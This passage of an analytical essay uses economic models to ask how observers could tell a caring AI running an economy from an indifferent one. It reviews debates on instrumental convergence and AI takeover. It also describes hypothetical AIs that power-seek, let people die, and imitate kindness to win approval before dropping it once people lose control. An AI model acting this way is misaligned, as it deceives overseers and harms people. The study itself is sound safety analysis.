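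That still isn't a likelihood ratio, since an indifferent AI with a curvature of 2 would also consume about half of output, as paperclips, and reinvest only 49 units. The ratio depends on whether caring and indifferent AIs tend to have different curvatures, and there is some reason to think they do. A tenth meal in a day is worth very little to a person, but nothing about paperclips makes the billionth less desirable than the first. If, for illustration, four in ten indifferent AIs and only one in ten caring AIs had a curvature low enough to reinvest 97 units, then seeing an AI reinvest that much would favour indifference by 4 to 1. Nobody knows the real proportions, and a caring AI that counted the welfare of a growing population might have a low curvature too, since each new person starts out hungry.

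The paperclip AI in the formula would spend its own 3 units on paperclips, and in the model it has no instrumental reason to give anything to people.

### The turnpike theorem

So far the two AIs have had the same patience and curvature. An older result in economics holds without that assumption when the planner cares only about what the economy contains at the end.

John von Neumann described an economy in which goods are used to make other goods, with constant returns to scale, so doubling the inputs always doubles the outputs. Such an economy has a maximum rate at which all stocks can grow together in fixed proportions. In 1949 Paul Samuelson conjectured that a planner with a distant deadline should keep the economy near this path of fastest balanced growth for most of the time, whatever mix of goods the planner wanted at the deadline. Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow published a version for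 two sectors in 1958, but their proof was not quite complete. Radner proved a more general version in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal with Regard only to Final States* (1961).

Suppose an AI starts with one robot, and each robot can build another robot, a hospital or a paperclip mill each year. The AI wants as many hospitals as possible after ten years. If its one robot builds hospitals from the start, it ends up with ten. If the robots build only robots for nine years, there are 512 of them, and they build 512 hospitals in the tenth year. An AI that wanted paperclip mills would also build only robots for nine years, then build 512 mills in the tenth. The two economies would be identical for the first nine years.

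Real growth needs several kinds of equipment at once, say two robots for every power station. Even an AI that wanted to end up with only power stations would stay close to that ratio most of the time, because it gives the fastest growth. This result is called the turnpike theorem. Fonseca explains the name in *Optimal Growth* by comparing the growth path to a fast road that rarely starts where you are or ends where you want to go, but is worth driving out to on a long trip and leaving near your destination.

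Radner proved that the number of periods a plan spends away from the fast path has an upper limit, however long the plan is. If the limit were ten years, spending could reveal the goal for half of a 20-year plan but at most a twentieth of a 200-year plan. An AI with a more distant goal would therefore give observers a longer uninformative record and no more time at the end to react.

Technology would change in the meantime. Keeler's *A Twisted Turnpike* (1970) examines how much of the theory still holds when production possibilities change. Under certain conditions, the prices associated with different efficient paths still converge, so an auditor who looked at relative prices might learn no more than one who looked at quantities.

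The theorem fits an indifferent AI better than a caring one, though, because Radner's planner places no value on the years before the end, and people have to live through them. Fonseca describes a version in which the planner values consumption along the way but must leave a certain amount of capital at the end. The planner saves just enough to meet the target on time, since saving more would reduce consumption for no purpose. The more distant the deadline, the more the best path resembles that of a planner with no deadline, so the final target still has little effect on the early years. But the path without a deadline depends on how the planner weighs consumption now against consumption later, and an AI that cares about the people alive today may give them more from the first year.

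### Instrumental convergence and its critics

The turnpike theorem is an exact example of Bostrom's much looser claim that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental ones. Steve Omohundro had argued much the same in 2008, and writers on AI call the idea instrumental convergence. It is one of the main reasons researchers give for expecting advanced AI to seek power over people.

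Turner and colleagues (2019) tried to prove something of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They took an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each, and studied how its best choice changes when the rewards are shuffled among the states. In one example, the agent can shut down, go left into a room or go right into a slightly larger one. Every reward function that favours left has a shuffled version that favours right, but some reward functions that favour right have no such counterpart. In this sense, most goals favour the move that keeps more options open. The original theorem guaranteed only that at least half of the shuffled versions would favour avoiding shutdown. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised that to three-quarters for the same example, where shutdown is only one of the four states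 in which the agent can stay for ever.

An economy with twice as many factories has more possible futures, but building them uses up output that people could have consumed. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) imagines an agent with a randomly chosen goal and defines power as the range of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, that the agent can bring about. If one option widens that range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even accept a small risk to get it. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power come close to doing this. But most actual choices, like building factories, open some possibilities and close others, so an outsider can't use a ranking by power to predict the choice without knowing the goal. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is partly true but may predict little, except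 for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. An AI in charge of an economy might be such an agent.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He separates three claims that are easy to confuse, from weakest to strongest: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He thinks people who make the usual arguments support the first claim but assume the other two. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his own goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

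Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions. An agent maximises its actual reward function, not shuffled versions of it, so the count shows how it will behave only if its designers could easily have given it one of those versions by accident. To show how odd the method can be, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions would lead the agent there. Either the danger is then easy to fix, or a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, in which case counting states is not a good guide to agents' goals.

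Thorstad's objections target the argument that advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. To explain why a caring and an indifferent AI might both build factories, we need only the claim he accepts, that resources are useful for a wide range of goals. His criticisms make heavy reinvestment look less sinister, since an AI can want capacity without being willing to harm people to get it. They also bear on the likelihood ratio, which depends on how probable each goal is given how developers build and train AI systems. We can't work out those probabilities by counting the conceivable goals that favour growth.

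The convergence also depends on the goals having no upper limit. An AI that wanted exactly a million paperclips, or only a decent life for everyone now alive, would have little use for more factories once it had enough to meet that goal. If an AI kept reinvesting 97% long after it could have met any modest goal, an observer could rule out modest goals but not open-ended ones, whether benevolent or not.

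### Where the two kinds of AI would part ways

Since a caring and an indifferent AI may reinvest identically, the most direct evidence of an AI's goals is what the economy consumes. Spending on meals and medical care is hard to explain if the AI only wants paperclips. But an AI can be nearly right about what people need and still kill them. Growiec and Prettner describe one whose objective covers only part of human consumption and leaves out something essential, such as fresh water or breathable air. Supplying the missing part uses resources without advancing the AI's objective, so the AI cuts it to the minimum. Until the AI has the technology to provide the rest without that part, people live normally, and its accounts would look just like those of a caring AI, down to the individual goods. An AI might also make the opposite mistake and count something harmful as consumption. Growiec and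 Prettner suggest a new and highly addictive drug as an example. An auditor would want to know both who received the goods and whether the goods left people better off.

The formula treats all capital as interchangeable. In a real economy, a vaccine plant can't make paperclips, and medical robots need different training from mining robots. A caring AI that planned to spend heavily on health in five years would have to build some specialised capacity beforehand, and an observer might notice that capacity well before the consumption began.

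A second difference should appear when good investments run out. With a curvature of 1, the planner in the formula consumes 2% of its capital every year, whatever the return. At a return of 70%, that is 3% of net output. If better technology stopped coming and the return fell, the share would rise to 10% at a return of 20% and to half at a return of 4%. At 2%, the AI would consume all its net output and stop growing. As growth slows, a caring AI should therefore spend a larger share of output on humans. An indifferent AI would also consume a larger share, but would spend the extra on paperclips or whatever else it wanted.

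The test could come in a dozen years or much later. Trammell and Korinek note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. If energy use doubled every year along with output, it would match that sunlight in a little over twelve years. Efficiency gains or power stations in space would delay the limit. Scarce resources might also slow growth without stopping it. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, where 5% of income goes to landowners, long-run growth settles at twenty times the rate of technical progress. An AI that had secured its position before the test came would have no reason to fear the result.

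### Deaths that growth cannot repair

People threatened by an AI's indifference need evidence sooner than that. They could look, for example, at deaths the AI could prevent now, cheaply and with known methods.

The case for reinvestment depends on later growth making up for what people go without now. Someone who gives up a better house this year can have a much better one in five years, but a person who dies this year for lack of an ordinary medicine gets nothing from that growth. A planner who cares about the people alive today should therefore treat survival differently from comfort. Growiec and Prettner build a version of this into their model by measuring consumption against the minimum needed to stay alive. If keeping everyone alive took 10 of the 100 units, an AI that cared about the people alive today would give them at least 10, whatever its curvature, and could return to a lower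 share once the economy had grown.

Saving these people would often slow the AI's growth only slightly. Suppose the AI in the example moved one more unit from factories to medicine at the start of the year. Its capital stock is about 143 units, so it would lose 0.7% of its capital. At its rate of growth, it would make up that loss in about four days, so it would reach every later level of output about four days late. If one unit could prevent a large number of deaths, an AI that declined to move it would be treating a four-day delay as more important than those people's lives.

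Suppose 90% of caring AIs would prevent such deaths, and 40% of indifferent ones would too, perhaps to keep people cooperative. An observer who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the AI was caring would raise that to 36% after seeing it prevent the deaths, or lower it to 4% after seeing it let people die. These figures are invented, but letting people die is likely to be stronger evidence than saving them, because an indifferent AI has some reasons to save people and a caring AI has few reasons not to. The test works only where the AI knows of the danger and has a remedy. If nobody can yet cure a disease, building laboratories may be the caring thing to do, and that appears in the accounts as reinvestment.

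Some theories of welfare would still permit delay. Growiec and Prettner set out three that an AI might follow:

- An AI that maximises total welfare, as Jeremy Bentham's followers would, counts the number of people as well as how well each one lives. In the model this has the effect of subtracting population growth from the discount rate. With population growth of 1%, the human share at a curvature of 1 falls from 3% to about 1.4%. If new people can make up for those who die, one unit invested for five years could support 33 people for every one it would have saved today.
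- An AI that maximises average welfare doesn't care how many people there are. Growiec and Prettner warn that it might prefer a small population, and that its methods could range from birth control to killing.
- An AI that follows John Rawls looks only at the worst-off person. It would divide this year's consumption equally, so it would not let someone die for lack of medicine while others lived in luxury. But it could still hold everyone's consumption down for the sake of later years.

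The argument for delay fails under other moral views. Thorstad mentions one, defended by the philosopher Jan Narveson, that creating happy people doesn't make the world better. An AI that held this view couldn't offset a death today with a new life later. An AI that cared about total welfare could, so a sick person would fare no better under it than under an indifferent AI. Failing to prevent deaths when doing so is cheap is therefore strong evidence that an AI doesn't care about people as individuals, but weaker evidence that it doesn't care about total welfare.

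Human extinction is the extreme case of a loss that growth can't repair. Growiec and Prettner calculate that a planner with a curvature of 1, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year would give up 87.5% of consumption in every future year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If a caring AI saw that its expansion was creating such a danger, it should spend heavily to reduce the danger or expand more slowly. If it could do nothing about the danger, it should give people more now. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner find that the risk of human extinction belongs in the discount rate, because later benefits are worth less if people may not be there to enjoy them. An unavoidable risk of 3% a year would raise the rate from 2% to 5%, and the human share in the example from 3% to 7%. An indifferent AI would not adjust its plans for people's sake, though it might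 take just as much care over threats to itself.

### When rivals have to grow

An AI with competitors may reinvest to keep up with them, whatever its final goals. Suppose two AI-run economies start out equal. One follows the first row of the table and gives people 3%, and the other follows the third row and gives them 51%. After ten years the first has 30 times the capacity of the second. If the larger economy can buy up the raw materials or win a war, the second AI has to match its rival's reinvestment or lose the power to help anyone. Both AIs then give people 3% and reinvest 97%, and the likelihood ratio for that reinvestment is close to 1, whatever the AIs' curvatures. Orders from human owners to expand could have the same effect.

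Growiec and Prettner expect a similar pressure on the people who hand decisions over to AI. A company might prefer to keep some human judgement in its decisions, but it may have to give that up if faster rivals do without it. Competition among economies can explain why an AI gives people 3 units instead of 51, but it is a weaker reason for cutting the 3 to zero, unless the contest is very close or very long. An AI that gave people nothing would grow at 70% instead of 68%, and after ten years it would be only about 22% larger than one that gave them 3 units.

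Competition might also shape the goals themselves. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that developers who build advanced AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would in effect be training it to pursue growth as a goal. They offer no experimental evidence for this. If they are right, an observer in a highly competitive economy should start with a higher probability that the AI wants growth for its own sake, but should also learn less from seeing it grow, because every surviving AI would be growing too.

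The competition between AIs may not last. Software can be copied perfectly onto any available hardware, and Growiec and Prettner think that small differences between rival AIs would compound until one of them dominated. An AI that had kept people's share low only to survive could then raise it safely. If the share stayed at 3% after its rivals had gone, and investment still had high returns, competition would no longer explain the figure. The AI could still be a caring one with a curvature of 1, so the observer would have to look at what the 3 units bought and whether anyone was dying for lack of a fourth.

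## Whether a small share for people shows a small concern for them

An AI that gives people 3 of every 100 units seems to care about them a little. Writers on AI safety have for years debated a more extreme case in which AIs that don't share their makers' goals have seized all power and could keep humanity alive with about a billionth of everything they will ever own. Some think even a very slight concern for people would lead an AI to use that share to keep them alive, while others think an AI could be slightly fond of people and still use none of what it owns for this.

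### Soares and Christiano

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argued that a powerful AI with no interest in people wouldn't spare the Earth just because the solar system holds far more energy. Soares is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI. He argued that such an AI would take the Sun's energy, leaving the Earth to freeze, and would also burn plants and animals if they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. It would also have a reason to get rid of people, since they might build a competing superintelligence. Horse numbers fell sharply after the car arrived, and Soares thinks the remaining horses are here because some people like them. An AI that liked having people around would keep them too, but he thought that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit was almost as hard as aligning it completely.

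Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied in the comments on Soares's post that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Most of that gain would come from speed, because the fastest industrial expansion would wreck the climate. Keeping the Earth habitable might slow the AI down by closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano argued that even a tiny preference about people, for or against, would outweigh such a small gain in resources.

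He still put the chance of billions of deaths after an AI takeover at about 50%. He thought pure indifference was a less likely cause than three others. AIs at war with one another might be unable to spare a few days, because the faster side could take most of the resources. A weak AI might kill people to secure its takeover. Or an AI might have some other preference that conflicted with our survival, such as great impatience or a dislike of humans.

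Soares agreed that an AI might well care a little about something like humans, but doubted that it would care about actual humans. People who set out to preserve a wilderness might end up removing the animals' suffering and changing the rest to suit their taste. An AI that preserved humanity in the same way could leave only an improved imitation of us.

When the two returned to the subject, Christiano defined kindness as spending resources to give "weak agents" what they want. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we can examine, and he thinks they would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources this way. AIs learn from human writing and developers reward them for seeming kind, so he saw no reason to expect them to spend a million times less on it. Soares replied that there are many ways to satisfy a weak agent's preferences and most would turn out badly for us.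 He asked whether an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would let it grow up. Christiano answered that people who find that their help horrifies the recipients normally try something else. Soares became slightly more inclined to think that an AI might keep people alive but warp them, rather than kill them.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, give more examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. They offer these as illustrations and don't expect AI to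 come even this close to kindness. They write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from the same supplement, that AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone.

The accounts could record several of these outcomes as spending on people, so the size of the human share wouldn't distinguish them from ordinary welfare. Christiano's answer suggests that it would be more useful to check whether the AI changes what it provides when people object to it.

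### What it would cost to keep people alive

Yudkowsky returned to the argument about the size of the solar system in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth would reduce its energy by that fraction. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. He would spend $77 on something he wanted, but his wanting it would explain the purchase far better than his wealth would.

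The essay's conclusion is much bleaker than Christiano's, but its estimate of the share of resources people would need falls within his range. Yudkowsky also gives a lower estimate, based on the roughly 100 watts that a human body runs on. At that rate, all of humanity needs about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He and Christiano disagree about how likely an AI is to want people alive, and in what way. Yudkowsky also points out that if Arnault spent his fortune $77 at a time on random things, the money would run out long before he reached any particular one. But AIs learn from text written by and about people, so their preferences aren't drawn at random from everything conceivable. That text could give them preferences about humans in particular, including bad ones.

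*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates how much an AI would lose by keeping people alive. Greenblatt describes it as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He thinks the main loss would come from delay. An AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then move everyone into them and carry on expanding. This would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Because the universe is expanding, galaxies keep passing out of reach and an AI that starts later gets fewer of them, but Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of its long-run resources. Preserving the Earth as well would take more, though probably still under a billionth. Scanning people's brains and keeping them only as software might take about a trillionth.

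Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that the AIs have a slight motive and that it is enough. The AIs might also have a much stronger motive, or not want to expand quickly, and these possibilities improve the odds a little. He ends up with a 15% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want people dead and 5% for deaths in the takeover itself, making about 25% for extinction. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die anyway. That adds about another 25%, bringing expected deaths to about 50% of all people.

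The 85% covers any motive, including trade with other civilisations that want humans kept alive. In the comments, Greenblatt guessed that about 60% of it came from such trade and 40% from the AI's own concern for people. He later estimated about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough to spend even a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. Greenblatt is one of the more hopeful people in this debate, and even on his estimates an AI that spared humanity might well do so because of trade.

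### When slight concern would fail

Greenblatt lists three ways in which an AI could have a slight motive to keep people alive and let them die anyway. It might be so impatient that a month's delay would lose it much more than a millionth of what it wants. It might be in an industrial race with other AIs and unable to agree with them to slow down. Or it might never get round to keeping people alive, just as large organisations rarely do a good job of cheap, minor tasks unrelated to their main business.

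Even slight impatience could stop an AI from saving people. A month's delay reduces the value of everything the AI will receive by a millionth if its discount rate is about 0.001% a year. The lowest rate in Growiec and Prettner's growth model is 200 times that, so every AI in the model would be far too impatient to wait a month for something worth a millionth. At 2%, a month's delay reduces the value by about 0.17%, more than a million times the billionth in Greenblatt's estimate. The model's caring planner would still save people, because people's consumption is its whole objective. But an AI with the same discount rate that mainly wanted something else would need a concern for people worth more than a thousandth of everything it wanted. Greenblatt counts that as a large motivation and gives it a chance of perhaps 30%. But he notes that very impatient AIs would gain less from a takeover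 and have more reason to make a deal with people instead.

The example ledger can be put in the same terms. Suppose the AI gives people a fixed amount of *m* units a year and reinvests the rest at a return *r*. Its capital K then grows by rK − m each year, so that

K(t) = (K_0 − m/r) e^(rt) + m/r

where K_0 is the capital it starts with. After the first few years the last term hardly matters, and the economy looks like one that gave people nothing but started with m/r less capital. With a return of 70% and a net output of 100, K_0 is about 143. Giving people 3 units a year for ever has the same long-run effect as losing 4.3 units of capital at the start, or 3%. The economy makes that up in ln(1/0.97)/0.7 years, which is 16 days.

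A human share of 3% in the first year could therefore come from an AI that was willing to delay getting everything it wanted by only 16 days. If it was perfectly patient, it would be giving up less than a billionth of its long-run resources. If it had a discount rate of 2%, it would be giving up about 0.09% of the value of its future, which is nearly a million times as much, or more. The ledger would look the same in both cases, and also if the AI intended to keep people's share at 3% as the economy grew. That would be a much bigger sacrifice, because the AI would fall further behind every year.

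### Peaches and apples

A reader who commented on Greenblatt's notes denied that "slight caring" implies using a slight percentage of resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 doesn't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Unless they want variety, they buy peaches every time. Likewise, if saving the Earth takes one galaxy out of an AI's billion, that galaxy contains a hundred billion stars, and the AI will weigh saving the Earth against whatever else it could do with those stars. The reader concluded that, contrary to what Greenblatt assumed, slight concern normally achieves nothing, and that an AI would need some extra feature, such as diminishing returns on everything else it wants, before slight concern could save anyone.

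Greenblatt answered that he was assuming neither diminishing returns nor a taste for variety. He used "slight caring" to mean that the AI would actually accept small losses in the decisions it faced, and he was happy to call the apple case a "slight preference" instead. He wrote that some kinds of caring lead you to set aside a billionth of your wealth even after you discover that you are enormously rich. He also thought that an AI might care about more than how matter ends up arranged. For example, most people wouldn't kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy, however useful the galaxy was.

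Suppose an AI must give up one galaxy to save people. An AI like the peach buyer puts a fixed value on their survival, say half a galaxy, so it would let them die whether it expected to own a billion galaxies or a trillion. A second AI is willing to give up a ten-billionth of whatever it has. That is only a tenth of a galaxy if it has a billion, so people die, but it is a hundred galaxies if it has a trillion, so people live. Greater wealth makes people safer only with the second kind of AI. Christiano's argument from low cost therefore works only if the AI resembles the second or values people's survival at more than one galaxy.

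In the utility function used earlier to separate weights from budget shares, the first AI treats people and galaxies as perfect substitutes, and the second has an elasticity of 1. A third kind of AI, which doesn't fit that function, follows a rule against killing people who already exist. It gives up whatever resources the rule requires, up to some limit, but it wouldn't create people if there were none. A commenter under Soares's post thought that AIs trained on human culture would be likely to acquire this kind of respect for boundaries.

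The first critic replied that setting aside a fraction of one's wealth suits humans, or a committee of competing interests, but poorly fits agents trained by reinforcement learning. Another reader thought that a superintelligence that disregarded scale the way humans do would lose many of its abilities. A third argued that an AI that picked up a slight concern for people might also pick up a slight concern for a vast number of other things, and that the delay could lose it more than it could set aside for any one of them.

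The peach argument shows that an AI that likes people slightly will not necessarily spend even a little on them. It can't refute Greenblatt's version, because he defines slight caring as a willingness to spend on people, but it is a reason to think that such caring is rarer than he estimates. How much rarer depends on whether training tends to produce AIs that maximise a single total or AIs that keep commitments and follow rules. Nobody in the exchange could settle that by argument, and none of them offered evidence from trained models.

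### What an observer could conclude

These kinds of concern lead to different patterns as an economy grows. Suppose net output starts at 100 units, of which people receive 3, and then doubles ten times to 102,400.

| What people receive | Units after ten doublings | Human share after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed fraction of output | 3,072 | 3% |
| An amount that grows with the square root of output | 96 | 0.09% |
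| A fixed amount | 3 | 0.003% |

People's share of spending can shrink without the AI caring less about them. In the second row the share falls by 97% while people become 32 times richer. In the third row they gain nothing from the growth, as might happen if the AI were following a rule to keep them alive or paying a fixed price for their cooperation. A falling share is evidence that the AI is unlike the caring planner in the growth model, but it fits an AI that wants people to have a decent life and would rather spend the rest on other things. A fall in the amount each person receives while output rises is much worse news, because the AI can afford the old amount more easily than before.

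A tiny but steady share is some evidence of concern if observers can rule out selfish reasons for the AI to spend on people. Even a billionth would then suggest that the AI sets aside a fraction for people or follows a rule about them, since the peach buyer almost never spends a tiny share. At any given price, it puts either everything or nothing into people. Observers could still learn little from the size of the share about how much people mattered to the AI. An AI that would give up a tenth of its resources to save humanity doesn't have to spend a tenth if a billionth is enough.

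If an AI refuses to spend a given amount to keep people alive, that amount puts an upper limit on its concern for them. If it had secured its power, knew how to keep people alive and let them die to save a billionth of its resources, then their lives were worth less to it than that billionth. An observer couldn't tell whether it was indifferent or had the peach buyer's slight preference, and the people would die either way. The inference is weaker early on, when rivals might overtake an AI that paused, and it doesn't apply if people can live on their own land without using any of the AI's output. National statistics that are accurate to within 1% can't distinguish a billionth from zero, so an observer would do better to check whether people are alive and fed.

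A tiny share of a vast economy can also be a fortune. If a billionth of the AI's resources amounted to a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, each person now alive could have about a dozen stars. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats a future like this as likely. In that future, people would survive but never regain control, and their quality of life would have no particular limit because living well takes relatively few resources. Yudkowsky and Soares object that it would be a tragedy for humanity to receive a billionth of a universe it might have filled. Their objection is to the size of the share, so it could be right even if everyone lived in luxury.

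In the first years of an AI-run economy, the amount matters more. Suppose again that keeping everyone alive takes 10 units a year and the AI gives 3. Giving 10 units a year forever would delay its expansion by 55 days, while giving 3 would delay it by 16. An AI that gave only 3 would be letting people starve in order to expand 39 days sooner.

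## Why an indifferent AI might spend on people

An AI with no concern for people could still have reasons to spend on them. People might produce something it wants, it might need their approval, or it might fear an audit. If it gave them 30 units instead of 3 for any of these reasons, it would look much kinder, and an observer might mistake its generosity for care.

### Paying for what people produce

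Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines an AI that gives human welfare no weight. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson removes people's protections one at a time and asks when the AI would still hold back from stealing everything.

In the mildest case, a government can punish theft, for instance by limiting the AI's electricity. If punishing the AI would hurt people less than tolerating the theft, the AI expects to be punished for stealing, so it pays the market price instead.

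Suppose the AI is too strong for any government to control, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring territories. If it takes everything, people will permanently move some of their mining to a rival's territory. The AI may therefore take only as much each year as they will tolerate.

Even if there are no rivals and nobody can leave, people still have some protection, because miners who have lost everything have no reason to mine much the following year. Thompson takes this idea from the political economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a territory gains from its prosperity, and so does better by taxing it than by taking everything.

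Whether people would flee or just work less, the AI faces the same calculation. Let S be what it gets in the first year by stealing everything, s what it can get in each later year after doing so, T what it gets every year by taking a moderate amount, and δ its yearly discount factor. Restraint pays if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI holds back as long as a unit next year is worth at least two-thirds of a unit now.

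In the bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. An AI that wants more zinc then has to pay in advance. It will pay if βE ≥ I, where E is what it gains from the trade, I is what it gets by ignoring people, and β is the discount for waiting for delivery. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

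An AI that can invest what it takes has a reason to want things early, even if, as Thompson expects, having no natural lifespan makes it patient. At the 70% return assumed for the example ledger, a unit seized today grows into about two units in a year, so a unit that arrives next year is worth about half as much, however long the AI expects to live. With the payoffs above, the AI would steal everything. Restraint would be the better choice only if people's output also grew by about a third every year, or if the AI's own growth slowed.

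People would also have to produce at least as much value as the AI could get by using the same resources another way. Thompson argues in a note that an AI could gain from human miners even if it were better at mining, because its computing power would have more valuable uses. This is the principle of comparative advantage. It implies that both sides can gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. Suppose people use 10 units of food, energy and land a year and mine zinc worth 12. If robots could turn the same 10 units into zinc worth 15, keeping the miners would leave the AI 3 units worse off each year.

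Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal from people, but it might still harm them as a side effect. He suggests that people could pay it to do less harm, but they would need something the AI wanted and couldn't more easily make or take. The case where the AI pays in advance also has a gap, because the game ends when people deliver the zinc, so the AI never has a chance to take its payment back.

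Trade is therefore a good explanation for spending only while the AI depends on human work, and it suggests that the spending would benefit workers. Thompson notes that even an AI that enslaved people would give them healthcare, food and education if this raised their output. So a clinic for miners is weak evidence that the AI cares about them. Treatment for people who will never work again is stronger evidence, although miners might refuse to work unless their parents were treated. The best time to look would be after robots had replaced the miners, because an AI that had funded the clinic only to get zinc would then have no reason to keep funding it.

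In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people receive a basic income but have no real work to offer in trade. The AI's need to keep them from interfering could explain the income.

### Paying for approval

The standard theory of this kind of spending comes from labour economics. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what an employer could learn from an applicant's education if education didn't improve anyone's work. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else.

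The less productive applicants won't get the education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, and the more productive ones will if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when *y*\* is between 1 and 2, so the employer can tell the two groups apart perfectly. If *y*\* is low enough, everyone may get the education just to avoid looking unproductive, and the employer learns nothing. The employer could never learn anything from education if it cost both groups the same.

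*Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994), a survey of the theory that followed, distinguishes a separating equilibrium, in which each type of agent sends a different signal, from a pooling equilibrium, in which all types send the same one.

Spending on people can work as a signal in the same way. Suppose people let an AI keep running the economy only if it spends at least *g* units on them, and this permission is worth 10 units to either kind of AI. An indifferent AI loses all of *g*, while a caring AI loses, say, only half of it because it values what people receive. The indifferent AI will then spend up to 10 units and the caring one up to 20, so the spending distinguishes them only if people demand between 10 and 20 units. If people demanded only the 3 units in the example ledger, both kinds of AI would spend them.

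Permission to run an economy is probably worth far more than 10 units. If it were worth more than 100, an indifferent AI would hand over the whole year's output to get it, so no amount of spending that year could distinguish an indifferent AI from a caring one.

Kreps and Sobel also describe equilibria in which an agent imitates another type only some of the time. An observer can then use Bayes' rule. Suppose caring and indifferent AIs are equally likely to begin with, a caring AI always spends generously, and an indifferent one does so with probability *m*. After seeing generous spending, the observer should put the probability that the AI is caring at

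0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5m) = 1 / (1 + m)

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that an AI cares about people, and we then see it spend on them. If an indifferent AI needs approval and would imitate a caring one 95% of the time, the spending raises that probability only to about 51%. If an indifferent AI would imitate a caring one 10% of the time, the same spending raises the probability to about 91%.

A long record of generosity may be only weak evidence that an AI cares about people. If an indifferent AI had an independent 95% chance each year of imitating a caring one, ten generous years would raise the probability that the AI cares from 50% to 63%. But an AI that needs approval this year will usually need it next year for the same reason, so ten years may provide little more evidence than one.

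### When approval stops mattering

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies how far to trust an agent whose motives are uncertain. The agent earns trust by being reliably useful, and in some situations it then benefits from exploiting that trust. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) applies this to politics, where an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend because it will have more opportunities later. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) observe that in models of this kind, an agent typically builds trust early and later destroys it by exploiting it.

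The good behaviour can last for almost the whole relationship. Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that a small doubt about a player's motives can make a reputation worth building even when the number of encounters is limited, and that the player may maintain that reputation until the last few encounters. In an AI-run economy, those last few encounters could come just as people lose the power to stop the AI.

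Suppose there are 1,000 AIs, half of them caring and half indifferent. While they need approval, all 500 caring AIs and 475 of the indifferent ones spend generously on people. Once they no longer need it, the caring AIs continue, but only 50 of the indifferent ones do, perhaps because people are still useful to them. The other 425 stop, so about 44% of the AIs that had looked caring abandon the people who trusted them. An observer could then be 91% confident that a still-generous AI cared, and certain that one that had stopped was indifferent, but by then people could no longer do anything about it.

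Axelrod (1979) found a similar danger in international conflict. A state that has a means of surprise risks revealing it by using it, which is a reason to save it for something important. So leaders may be most overconfident in predicting their opponents just when the stakes are large. Axelrod also warned that better observation technology might increase the potential for deception. In general, an optimiser can hide its preferences if it is willing to satisfy them less fully.

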